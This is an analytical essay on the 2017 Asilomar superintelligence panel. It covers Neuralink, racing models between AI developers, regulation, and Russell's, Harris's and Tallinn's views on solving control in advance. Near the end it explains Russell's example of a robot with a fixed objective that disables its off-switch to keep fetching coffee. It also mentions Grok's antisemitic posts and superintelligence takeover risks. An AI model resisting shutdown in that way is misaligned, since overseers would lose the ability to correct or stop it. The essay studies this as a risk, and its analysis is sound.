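In Kurzweil's version of the merger, the machine's thinking becomes part of our own, so it cannot outpace us. Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Nearer or Still Impossible?* (2020) reports that in 2019 he predicted people would merge with their computers by 2045, and that our intelligence would then be partly biological and partly not. But only the non-biological part grows. If the two parts start out equal and the non-biological part doubles every year, the biological part makes up about a thousandth of the whole after ten years. Kurzweil could reply that people change gradually all their lives and remain themselves. That may be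 true, but the reply works only if the growing part keeps the values of the biological part, and ensuring that is the alignment problem again.

Musk's own forecast adds a timing problem. He told the panel that a machine as smart as the most inventive human might surpass all of humanity within days. If he was right, the interface would have to be working and widely used before human-level AI arrives. Kurzweil expected people to recognise human-level AI only some years after its arrival, which would make that deadline hard to identify.

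### What Neuralink has built

Musk was already trying to build the interface when he recommended it. Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, says he founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, in 2016. Fortune reported at the time that in April 2017, soon after the company became publicly known, he wrote on Twitter that its aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other". Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes a later interview in which he said the long-term aim was symbiosis with AI, which he thought was "probably on the order of a decade" away.

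Noland Arbaugh received the first implant on 28 January 2024. He had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016 and used a stick in his mouth to work a screen. According to Vance, a surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The device reads the activity of nearby neurons and sends it wirelessly to a computer, so Arbaugh can move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

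Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a fan site's summary of the company's own publications, gives the most useful figures. Neuralink says an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, that several participants have reached this range, and that one passed 10 in his first week. Participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. Some threads in Arbaugh's brain retracted, and Neuralink says that after it made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also reports no serious harm from the device.

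This is a remarkable result for people who cannot move. It is less encouraging as a test of Musk's argument, because the implant has brought paralysed people up to roughly the 10 bits per second that he complained of in Dubai. Reaching a trillion would take about 36 more doublings. The comparison is rough, since the company's figure measures cursor control and Musk's was a round number for human output in general. But no participant has yet used an implant to communicate much faster than a healthy person can with a mouse, and the argument made on the panel depends on that being possible.

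Recent work has moved closer to what Musk described. NDTV Profit's *Heartfelt Breakthrough* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Neuralink showed a man who cannot speak telling his partner "I love you" through software that turned his intended speech into sound. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a participant who uses his implant to give instructions to Grok, the AI system made by Musk's AI company, which then carries out tasks on a computer. This is a direct link of a sort between a brain and an AI agent, but it is a prototype with one user, and Neuralink has published nothing on its speed, accuracy or reliability. The link restores the man's lost ability to do what others can do by typing a request, but it does not make the agent any easier to control.

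Neuralink's implant also has few users. The company had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a product. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the agency has allowed a trial, not approved the implant. If the number of users doubled every year from 30, it would take 28 years to reach everyone on Earth.

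Progress may not stay that steady. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company now trains its decoding software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings. In one experiment, it transferred a model from one participant to another with 99% of the model unchanged, and the transferred model outperformed the second participant's previous software. If that holds up in more people, new users will need much less calibration, though each will still need surgery to open the skull.

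### AI for everyone

Musk's condition about access doesn't depend on implants, and an economist's question tested it during the session. The Trustless Computing Association's notes call the questioner "Eric Rinolson of MIT", almost certainly a mishearing of Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies technology and work. He asked whether AI has winner-take-all effects, so that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead, and what mechanisms could spread the gains. He also recalled a remark from the day before that people care about how their income compares with others' as well as its absolute size. Musk may have been answering him when he repeated his two conditions. If so, he restated the goal without giving a mechanism.

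Acton's remark sums up the case for wide access. If ten organisations control the most powerful systems and each has a 1% chance every year of trying to seize power with them, the chance that at least one tries is nearly 10% a year. Spreading the systems among millions of people would leave no organisation with an overwhelming advantage. Musk's talk of dictators suggests that a seizure of power was the danger he had in mind.

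But wide access includes people nobody has vetted. If ten million people have a system that could help them kill on a large scale, and one in a million wants to, there are ten would-be killers. Musk could answer that these ten face 9,999,990 others with equally good tools, most of whom would rather stay alive. How much that helps depends on the weapon. In computer security the defenders have a fair chance, because software companies can fix a flaw and send the fix to everyone within days. But a new disease could spread around the world while the defenders were still making the vaccine, however clever their AI. So wide access protects better against tyranny but increases the danger from attacks that move faster than the defence, and nobody on the panel had a way to weigh the two.

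Musk's proposal makes much more sense if takeoff is slow, but his estimate was "days". If the leading system can outgrow everyone else's within a week, a person with last week's version is hardly better protected than a person with none. Equal access would then require everyone to get the newest system at the same moment, with enough computing power to run it.

It also matters who grants the access. Musk told Axios that he wanted to prevent governments and large corporations from holding a monopoly on intelligence. The implant he proposes for this comes from a company he controls and depends on that company's software. Customers who can lose a service when its owner changes the terms do not have power in Acton's sense.

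### Kurzweil's politics

Kurzweil's remark that human-level AI "therefore is human" seems to confuse two meanings of "human". "Human-level" describes an ability, and a crane that can lift as much as a man is not a man. More charitably, he may have meant that AI systems will take on human purposes and faults because people make them. The way today's chatbots learn, from enormous amounts of human writing, lends some support to this reading. In July 2025 Grok attacked Jews in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*), echoing the sort of thing people had already written.

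Kurzweil's conclusion that making AI ethical is the same problem as making people ethical still goes too far. The company behind Grok removed most of the posts and said it had taken action against hate speech. Machines are easier to correct than people because developers can change their software, and nobody can change a person's character that way. But machines are also harder to deal with because a single faulty model can talk to millions of people at once. Kurzweil's comparison also covers only machines at the human level. What we know about raising decent children assumes that the parents know more than the child for the first fifteen years or so. With a superintelligence, the people raising it would be at a disadvantage from the start.

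His political argument is stronger. He asked the panel to imagine that engineers had built the safest AI possible, but that the political system had become totalitarian, either in one part of the world or under a world government. He said the result would still be terrible, so part of the struggle is over politics and social policy. Patrick Lin remembered this as one of the conference's most striking moments. He told Conn that a system able to match any values it was given would not be good enough, because some people have bad values.

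Solving the control problem could make this danger worse. Past tyrants needed soldiers and clerks, who sometimes refused or changed sides. A ruler with perfectly obedient machines would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Musk's interface raises the same worry on a more personal level. Participants in Neuralink's speech trial used to start and stop the decoding with a physical button, and Chip.pl reports that the company has tested software that detects from brain activity when the user means to speak. This is clearly an improvement for someone losing control of their muscles to ALS, a progressive nerve disease, but people in a police state would have reason to keep a button that lets them stop the decoding.

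Those who worry mainly about control can reply that it has to come first, because people have overthrown bad governments many times, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody to overthrow it. Kurzweil said the technical work was not enough, without denying that it was necessary. According to 33rd Square, he preferred a gradual arrival, with engineers settling the ethics of each application, such as self-driving cars, as it comes. A gradual arrival would also help politically, because parliaments could not debate a change that took only a few days.

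### Musk on regulators

Musk also reluctantly supported government regulation of AI. On the panel he said that he was not the biggest fan of regulators, who are a bit of a "buzzkill", but that aircraft, cars, drugs and food all have them because all pose a risk to the public. He thought AI belonged on the list and that regulation would come. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a rare case in which government should act early, according to the e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He presumably meant before the first disaster, unlike in aviation, where rules grew largely out of crashes.

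The comparison with aviation doesn't fit all of Musk's views. Aviation authorities can do their work because few companies build airliners, but if anyone who wants powerful AI can have it, as he hoped, a regulator has millions of users to watch. One way to reconcile his proposals is to inspect the makers and leave the users alone, though that does little about misuse.

Musk was still asking for oversight in November 2023, when he appeared with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at the end of a summit on AI safety. According to Fortune (2023), he said regulation would be annoying but "having a referee is a good thing". Press accounts differ on how alarmed he was. Fortune quotes him calling AI the "most disruptive force in history", while GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* gives the phrase as "most destructive".

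In September 2026 Musk opposed a proposal by Hassabis for an oversight body funded by the AI industry and modelled on the authority that polices American stockbrokers. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump*, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang spoke separately to President Trump against the proposal, and the administration did not pursue it. Their main complaint was that the body might give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

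This is less of a reversal than it looks, because an industry body is not the government agency Musk described in 2017, and fear of concentrated power was half of his argument on the panel. But he also owned a competitor of the three laboratories, so his principle and his commercial interest supported the same position, and an outsider cannot tell which mattered more. That same month he wrote "Dario is right" when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace. TVN24's *Bez zmian. Ta trójka miała przekonać Trumpa* notes that Musk's company, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, had not set out a plan to slow down or to coordinate with others.

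### xAI and the odds

That company began as xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 after leaving OpenAI in 2018. He had disagreed with the other founders, and OpenAI says he wanted to build a competing system inside Tesla. xAI's first model, Grok, went to a group of testers within days of his conversation with Sunak. In 2024 the company had raised $6 billion by October and was reportedly seeking more at a valuation of about $40 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*).

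Someone who thinks AI may end civilisation can still have reasons to build it. If superintelligence is coming anyway, as Musk told the panel, then one more developer makes a monopoly less likely. But every other developer can reason the same way, and together they create the rush that all of them say they fear. Hetzner judges that Musk put speed ahead of safety in trying to catch OpenAI.

In October 2024 Musk told an audience in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great but had perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of going bad. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 he again expected a good outcome and said that if it turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类* (2026), a second-hand Chinese account of an interview with The Economist, says that he did not deny the 10% to 20% range when the interviewer put it to him, and its headline attributes to him the advice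 to enjoy the journey. In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had given him the same range, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Later that month, Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* reported that Musk had told China Media Group the odds were about 90% good and 10% bad.

Musk's estimate hardly moved between 2024 and 2026, which is odd because AI systems improved enormously in that time and his own laboratory went from newcomer to serious competitor. This suggests he was saying "probably fine, but worry" more than reporting a calculation. The estimate is also vague, since "goes bad" could mean extinction or something much milder, and he gave no date.

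Other people's estimates also vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which 89 people, including superforecasters with good prediction records, put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38%, about a twenty-sixth of Musk's lowest figure. In 2023, a group of nine forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. The newspaper quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who writes that forecasts differ so widely because "we are clueless", though she suspects the lower ones are nearer the truth. She also told the newspaper in an interview that the people carrying most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions.

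## Bostrom and Hassabis: the leading developer must be able to slow down

Bostrom and Hassabis talked mainly about the few people who make the decisions. Both worried that whoever was about to build superintelligence would be too rushed to check it. Bostrom hoped the leader would be far enough ahead to stop for a few months. Hassabis hoped the leading developers would agree on safety procedures, and perhaps on a long wait.

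### Bostrom's argument

The panel discussed how to slow AI down. According to the Trustless Computing Association's notes, Bostrom called the overall speed of progress "a fairly hard variable to change" because big forces are pushing on it. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) describes the commercial forces, with the money, prestige and market power going to the first team to make a breakthrough. It also quotes Musk's warning that if your competitor races towards AI and you don't, "they will crush you".

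According to the notes, Bostrom also said it would be great if the transition to superintelligence went slowly. But he found it hard to see how it could, because the advantages of getting there first are so large. If the winner gains a decisive lead over everyone else, a developer that waits even a month gives its rivals more time to get there first.

Bostrom therefore looked for the "highest elasticity option", meaning the one where a given effort would change the outcome most. He thought this was to ensure that whoever reaches superintelligence first has enough of a lead to go slowly for a few months during the transition.

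The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its length. Suppose human-level AI is twenty years away. If governments made every laboratory work 10% more slowly, it would arrive about two years later, but researchers would spend most of the extra time studying systems quite unlike the dangerous one. A six-month pause at the end would be much shorter, but researchers could study the dangerous system itself, and they would need to convince only one developer to pause. However, laws and institutions change slowly, and six months would give them little time to adapt.

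The weakest premise may be that the overall pace is hard to change. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. The group agrees with Bostrom that people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether, but it thinks they can postpone it until the world is ready. The proposal does not show that anyone can carry it out, and Bostrom claimed only that the pace is hard to change "very much".

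### The talk before the panel

Bostrom repeated a suggestion from his talk that afternoon that the control problem interacts with what he called the governance problem, the question of who should run advanced AI and under what rules. He reasoned that a control method that takes time to apply is useless if the developer has no time.

Much of Bostrom's talk concerned openness, on which he had recently published a report. He listed things developers can share, including safety measures, values, source code, scientific results and training data. He observed that openness reduces the gap between the leading developer and its nearest follower. He tentatively put the gap at a couple of years if developers shared little and a few months if they shared a lot. It would be zero if they shared everything.

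Bostrom acknowledged that a small gap has one clear benefit, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the gains. But he listed three suppositions, any of which would lead to what his slides call "doom".

Safety may require significant extra work after the AI is complete, and without a lead, a developer who stops to do that work loses to one who does not. A safe system may also perform worse than an unsafe one, at least initially. A lead helps less in this case, because the disadvantage continues after the safety work is finished. For example, a careful developer who is six months ahead but progresses at four-fifths of its rival's speed loses a fifth of a month every month, so the rival catches up after thirty months.

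The last is the "vulnerable world hypothesis", that at some level of technology attack becomes so much easier than defence that any small group of reasonably competent people could destroy the world. Bostrom gave biotechnology and nanotechnology as possible examples. If this is true of the world after AI, slowing down for a few months doesn't solve the problem, because the danger comes from how many people have the technology.

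Bostrom recommended "openness for now" and preparation for a more collaborative approach later, in which trusted leading groups would coordinate their research or, ideally, pool it. These groups would develop the ability to withhold science and algorithms until sharing them was safe, and they would credibly commit to sharing the benefits and the influence.

A laboratory that stops publishing after years of openness signals to its rivals that it has found something important, and they may well speed up. The kinds of openness on Bostrom's list also differ in their effects. Publishing a test for dangerous behaviour helps rivals to be careful without helping them much to catch up, so a developer could keep publishing safety work after it stopped publishing the rest.

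### Two months or twelve

Suppose that developer A finishes a human-level system on 1 January and needs six months to check that it is safe. Developer B is working on a similar system and will launch it without a check. Whether A can finish the check before B launches depends on how far behind B is and how fast B is progressing.

| B's distance behind A | B's pace | B launches after | What happens to A's check |
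|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Normal | 2 months | B launches four months before A finishes |
| 12 months | Normal | 12 months | A finishes with six months to spare |
| 12 months | Double | 6 months | A finishes just as B launches |
| 12 months | Triple | 4 months | B launches two months before A finishes |
| 12 months | B steals A's system | At once | A has no time at all |

Whether A can slow down therefore depends on more than the length of its lead. A one-year lead shrinks to four months if the rival triples its pace. A rival might speed up because it raised more money, hired A's engineers, read A's papers or learned that such a system was possible. Good computer security may protect the check as much as good research does.

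Suppose, with invented figures, that an unchecked system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a checked one has a 5% chance. If A has a twelve-month lead, it does the check and the risk falls from 30% to 5%. If A has a two-month lead, checking achieves almost nothing, because B launches first and the world faces the 30% risk anyway. A may as well launch on 1 January, even if it is fully convinced of the danger.

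In practice A would not know its lead exactly. Suppose it is equally likely to be two months or twelve. If A launches at once, it has a 70% chance of success. If it starts the check, it has a 47.5% chance of succeeding itself (half of 95%) and a 35% chance of seeing B succeed (half of 70%). The check therefore raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 70% to 82.5%. But a developer that cares only about its own success will launch at once, because the check lowers its own chance from 70% to 47.5%. The check is worth starting only if A thinks B's success would be at least 64% as good as its own.

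### The racing model

Bostrom had studied this effect of rivalry before. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

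A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the next team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.1, and winning that way is worth 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.1, because the leader has a 0.2 chance of success and the follower values that success at 0.5. So the follower has no reason to cut further. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the follower could win at 0.2, which is better for it than the 0.15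 it would get by losing. The leader therefore stays at 0.2, with an 80% chance of disaster.

In this model, either a longer lead or less enmity can make the leader safer. The leader in the example could become completely safe by extending its lead from 0.1 to 0.5, or by keeping the same lead while enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.1. This supports Hassabis's wish for cooperation as much as Bostrom's remark on the panel.

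More teams usually raise the risk of disaster because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to about 42%.

The most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither knows anybody's capability, including its own, and 67% if both know both capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows exactly how much safety to give up, while a team without this information has to allow for the chance that it would have won anyway. This is a reason to be careful about openness, and it may be why Bostrom put "capability"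 in brackets when he listed the things that developers could share.

Armstrong and colleagues present their model as simple, and nobody can measure enmity or capability on its scales, so its percentages indicate only the direction of each effect. The model also assumes that the teams know how dangerous their shortcuts are. A real leader who thought the risk was negligible would not use a long lead to work on safety, and would probably use it to get further ahead or to make money. Bostrom's remedy gives the leader time to be cautious, but the leader must also want to be cautious.

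### Hassabis and the agreement

Hassabis had more reason than most to think about this because his own company might be the leader or the follower. When asked for a core challenge to tackle now, he chose the coordination problem. According to the Trustless Computing Association, he wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners. He expected them to cut safety first because it doesn't add to a system's capability and may even "hold it back a bit".

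That is only partly true. A customer wants a program that does what it is told, so some safety work pays for itself. John Havens of the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, told Conn that companies that take the time to meet safety standards earn more trust. Competition is much less likely to make companies pay for protection against a rare catastrophe, because a company that prevents one bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit.

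The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that cutting corners is "really just an act of selfishness", since the only reason to race is that you expect a disproportionate share of the benefits. The racing model suggests that a team may also race because it fears what a rival would do with the technology, and may think it is protecting everybody. A promise to share the profits might satisfy a selfish team, but it would not reassure one that feared its rival's intentions.

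Hassabis thought the most capable developers should agree on safety procedures. He also thought it would be good if they agreed that they needed three years to verify their systems. He seems to have meant three years as an example, but it is much longer than Bostrom's few months, and longer than the couple of years that Bostrom suggested as the gap when developers share little. A lead might cover a six-month check, but no lead that Bostrom thought likely would cover a three-year one. If checking a superintelligence takes years, only the second of the two remedies, a binding agreement, could work.

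An agreement is also less likely to hold when more developers sign it. If each developer has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two developers and 59% with five. A longer wait makes breaking the agreement more tempting, because a developer that cheats gains more time.

The conference did adopt a principle on the subject, which reads "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." It includes no procedure, inspector or penalty. Susan Craw, a professor of AI who commented on the principle for Conn, thought it would be difficult to police except by people accepting it.

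The geneticists who met at Asilomar in 1975 reached a more definite agreement. A reader of Slate Star Codex recalled that they banned several kinds of experiment, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous organisms, and complained that the ban had merely delayed science. Others replied that it was sensible given how little anyone knew. The scientists did agree to wait, but they had less to lose by waiting, since nobody expected the first laboratory to clone a toxin gene to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

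Hassabis expected coordination among national governments to be even harder. The conference was not well placed to help. Siskind reported that its guests were mostly Americans and Europeans, some with good connections to their own governments, and that they realised they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. He ended by asking any Chinese or Russian researchers reading his report to get in touch.

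Hassabis has not become more hopeful. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement, he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them. He compared the problem to climate change, where he saw less cooperation than before. In 2026 he still worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

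He had also wanted people to start early. In 2018 he told Metz that "we need to use the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare for the decades ahead. An agreement negotiated after somebody has a human-level system would come too late, as the check does, because each week of negotiation uses up some of the lead.

### Combining the two, and who holds the power

Seeking a lead can conflict with seeking an agreement, because developers build a lead by keeping secrets and outspending their rivals, which tends to undermine trust. A developer that is a year ahead has little to gain from signing an agreement, while its followers would welcome one that made it wait for them. Verification is also difficult because inspectors have to find out what each laboratory can do, and if that information leaks, it may encourage the calculation that makes the race dangerous in the racing model. But Armstrong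 and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

The two proposals can also help each other. If inspectors visit every six months, a cheat who is two months behind could overtake the leader between visits, but one who is a year behind at a normal pace could not, so the others would have time to respond. Bostrom's plan for trusted groups to pool their research probably gives the two proposals their best chance of working together, because the members would have an agreement with one another and a lead over everybody outside.

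It also gives the members a great deal of power. A group with a six-month lead could use that time to make its position permanent instead of running safety tests. Bostrom's promise to share benefits and influence is meant to prevent this, but it is hard to see who would enforce it against a group that had both superintelligence and a six-month lead. Musk wanted wide access to AI because of the same fear, but wide access removes the lead and could be fatal if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

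One remark on the panel went further than Bostrom's plan. The speaker said that the transition might go slowly only if there were a single potential developer, who could then "stop and think", and that this was perhaps an argument for a society in which AI is "restricted and unified". The Trustless Computing Association's notes attribute the remark to Bostrom, but they are an amateur transcription with many errors, so the attribution is uncertain. The remark resembles his slides, which also propose pooling research and holding some of it back, but elsewhere on the panel he spoke of a leader with rivals behind it, which is a weaker requirement.

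Brynjolfsson's question from the floor about winner-take-all effects matters for this argument as well as for Musk's. If AI does favour whoever is ahead, Bostrom's condition may be easier to meet than it looks. If the leader's system helped with its research enough to widen its lead by a quarter each month, a lead of two months would grow to more than six after five months. The leader could then do the check without losing its lead, but only if it waited until then to start, and in the meantime it would be racing with an unchecked system. By the end of the check it would also be very hard to catch, which is the outcome that worried Brynjolfsson. He also recalled a remark about relative income by Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. If Hoffman was right, a leader who made everyone richer could still leave many people feeling worse off.

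Hassabis said nobody had thought enough about how many such systems there should be or who should set their goals. If one developer wins with a secure lead, it settles both questions by default, because there will be one system, at least for a while, and its makers will choose its goals. Developers who negotiated an agreement would have to discuss the questions openly, which might make the agreement harder to reach.

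## Russell, Harris and Tallinn: control has to be solved in advance

Bostrom guessed that making a superintelligence safe would take a few months, and Hassabis guessed three years. Harris told the panel that nobody knows how long it would take. According to Big Think, he spoke of an "illusion that the time horizon matters". He said people who expect superintelligence in 50 or 100 years find that "totally consoling", but they are assuming that is long enough to learn how to build it safely. Russell and Tallinn also thought that the work had to start early, and Russell had a proposal for what it should be.

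### Harris and the distant date

Harris had made the same argument at more length in his 2016 TED talk. With the missing steps filled in from that talk, it goes roughly as follows.

1. Unless a catastrophe stops them, people will keep improving their machines and will eventually build a superintelligence.
2. Making it safe will take some amount of work, and nobody knows how much.
3. Developers have to finish that work first, because they probably get only one chance to set the starting conditions.
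4. So a distant date is reassuring only to someone who knows that the work will take less time than that, and nobody knows this.

Harris supported the third step with a calculation about speed. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do about 20,000 years of their work in a week. If its makers turned it on on a Monday and noticed a mistake on Friday, it would have had more than ten thousand years to think. But faster circuits don't necessarily mean faster thinking, since one thought may take an enormous number of circuit steps, and much research has to wait for experiments. If the machine were only ten times faster than its makers, they might well get a second chance.

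Harris went too far in the TED talk when he called any mention of the time horizon a "total non sequitur", because the date greatly affects the odds of finishing the safety work in time. Suppose that work will take 10, 30, 60 or 90 years, each equally likely, and that it begins today. If superintelligence arrives in 20 years, researchers have a one in four chance of finishing. If it arrives in 50 years the chance is even, and if it arrives in 100 they are certain to finish. Harris is still right that the date alone should not console anyone, because an even chance of failure is terrible when the stakes are this high.

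He also borrowed an analogy from Russell, in which aliens announce that they will land in 50 years and people just count down the months. In an early set of Russell's slides, the United Nations answers the aliens with an out-of-office message. The analogy is an effective argument against complacency, but it is inexact because the aliens would come whatever we did, while a superintelligence will arrive only if people build it. Harris thought this made no practical difference, because intelligence is so valuable that there is "no brake to pull".

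Russell disagreed with him about whether research can be restrained. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, his talk at Asilomar the day before the panel, Russell (2017) answered the claim that nobody can control research by pointing out that we do not genetically engineer humans. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had done so, and a court later sent him to prison. One known breach is a fairly good record for a worldwide taboo, but a single breach with superintelligence might be disastrous.

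Harris thought delay would do harm, because in his view we already suffer from having too little intelligence to cure diseases such as cancer. That harm can be roughly weighed against the risk of extinction. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Even if a safe superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, waiting a year would be worthwhile if the delay cut the risk of killing everybody by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence could prevent only the 10 million or so deaths from cancer, the threshold would be about 0.125 points. This counts only people alive today, and anyone who also cares about later generations should accept a longer wait. But a year's delay without progress on safety would allow just as many deaths without reducing the risk.

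Harris admitted at TED that he had no solution, but he argued against joining AI to our brains, which Musk later proposed to the panel. He said that building a superintelligence alone was probably easier than also completing the neuroscience needed to connect it to us, so developers in a race would build the superintelligence first. He wanted something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to build AI in line with our interests.

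### Brooks's reply

In his 2018 debate with Brooks in Palm Springs, Harris warned that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. Brooks accused him of making this up and, as Metz reports it, implied that the reasoning was unscientific because nobody could prove it right or wrong. Harris replied, "I would take this personally, if it actually made sense."

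Brooks's objection was a good line, but it did not answer Harris. Part of Harris's argument can easily be tested. He says nobody knows how long the safety work will take, and Brooks could have refuted him with a well-founded estimate. Brooks was right that no experiment can settle the warning about the arms race beforehand, because it is a forecast about something that will happen only once. But the same is true of the opposite forecast, that researchers will have plenty of time, so his objection gives no reason to prefer it.

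In the text of a talk for an earlier Future of Life Institute conference, apparently the one in Puerto Rico in 2015, Tallinn described a precedent from the Manhattan Project. Physicists there asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and since they could not find out by trying, they calculated the answer. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in report LA-602. Tallinn dated the report to six months before the first bomb test, but it is dated 1946, a year after the test. The physicists had considered the question during the war, so the error does not undermine his point. He was answering people who liken AI safety researchers to doomsday prophets, a comparison he thought made sober analysis harder to hear.

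The physicists could calculate their risk because they knew how much energy the reactions would release and how quickly hot air would lose it. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do, so Harris could only argue for his conclusion. Tallinn seems to have seen this weakness. He urged the safety groups to write code and formal models, so that others would stop mistaking their ideas for "post-modernist babbling".

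### Whether it was too early

Etzioni, who went on stage after the debate, made the more practical objection that AI systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend so much time worrying about superintelligence. A stronger objection to Harris along these lines is that engineers cannot make a machine safe when they have no idea how it will work.

In the earlier example, the benefit of starting now depends on how useful early work is. Suppose superintelligence is 50 years away. If early work is as useful as later work, researchers who start now have an even chance of finishing in time, and those who wait 25 years have one chance in four. But if nobody knows the design for the first 25 years, and a year's work in that period is worth only a tenth of a year's work later, starting now adds the equivalent of two and a half years to the later 25. The total of 27.5 falls short of the 30 needed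 in the second case, so the early start does not improve the odds. Harris's argument shows that we may run out of time, but not that work done today would help.

Russell had two replies on his slides. The first asked when exactly we should start to worry if we knew that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2066. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a distant date settles the matter, but not to Etzioni, because we know what asteroids are and roughly how to deflect one. The second, better reply was to Ng, who had compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Russell said it was more as if we were spending billions on moving humanity to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe". The colonists will need air whatever their rocket looks like. If some problems of control are like that, researchers can work on them without knowing how a superintelligence will be designed.

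### Tallinn's rocket

Tallinn gave his Asilomar talk shortly before the panel and may have put things differently there, but the earlier text explains why a programmer might think that some problems do not depend on the design. When his eldest daughter was about one and a half, she used to climb onto his chair, slam the keyboard and yell "DAMMIT", as she had seen him do. He said programmers learn from such moments that computers always do exactly what you tell them and almost never what you wanted.

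Tallinn took his example from Russell. If you program a self-driving car to get somewhere as quickly as possible, the passengers will arrive covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters. Telling it to obey the speed limit doesn't help much, because the car will still accelerate and brake as hard as it can. The machine may push anything the instructions leave out to an extreme if that helps it achieve what they include. A cleverer machine finds more of these extremes, so he concluded that developers must increase a system's capability and constrain its behaviour "in concert".

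He ended with a rocket metaphor, saying that a rocket's makers should first maximise acceleration but that steering should gradually become their main concern. Since nobody can fit a steering system in flight, the metaphor implies that the builders have designed one before launch. It still sounds more relaxed than Harris's position, because it suggests that speed is the right priority at the start.

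Tallinn had reason to doubt that there would be much warning. When he was on DeepMind's board, Hassabis showed him a video of a program that had taught itself the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball. The program had worked out how to send the ball behind the wall. As a technologist, Tallinn marvelled at it, but he also thought he was watching a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin, with a sudden ability that nobody expected.

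Tallinn found it unhelpful that programmers habitually assume they can always stop a program and debug it. Russell's proposal begins with this assumption.

### Russell's uncertain machine

Written accounts of the panel record little from Russell beyond his "yes" to each of the first two questions, so his position here is taken from his talk the day before. He began by saying that engineers normally build AI by giving a machine an objective to pursue, and that economists and control engineers likewise treat the objective as given. If the objective is wrong, a better machine does more harm. Russell's example was King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

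A fixed objective also gives the machine a reason to stay switched on. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch the coffee. It has no fear of death, but it "can't fetch the coffee" if it is dead, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch. Leaving self-preservation out of its goals does not help, because it still has to stay on to fetch the coffee. People cannot count on reaching the switch first, since a superintelligent machine would anticipate that.

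Russell proposed building robots without a fixed objective. The robot's only aim would be to realise human values, but it would start out uncertain what those values are and would learn about them mainly by watching what people do. It would then have reason to ask questions before acting, and people would have reason to teach it.

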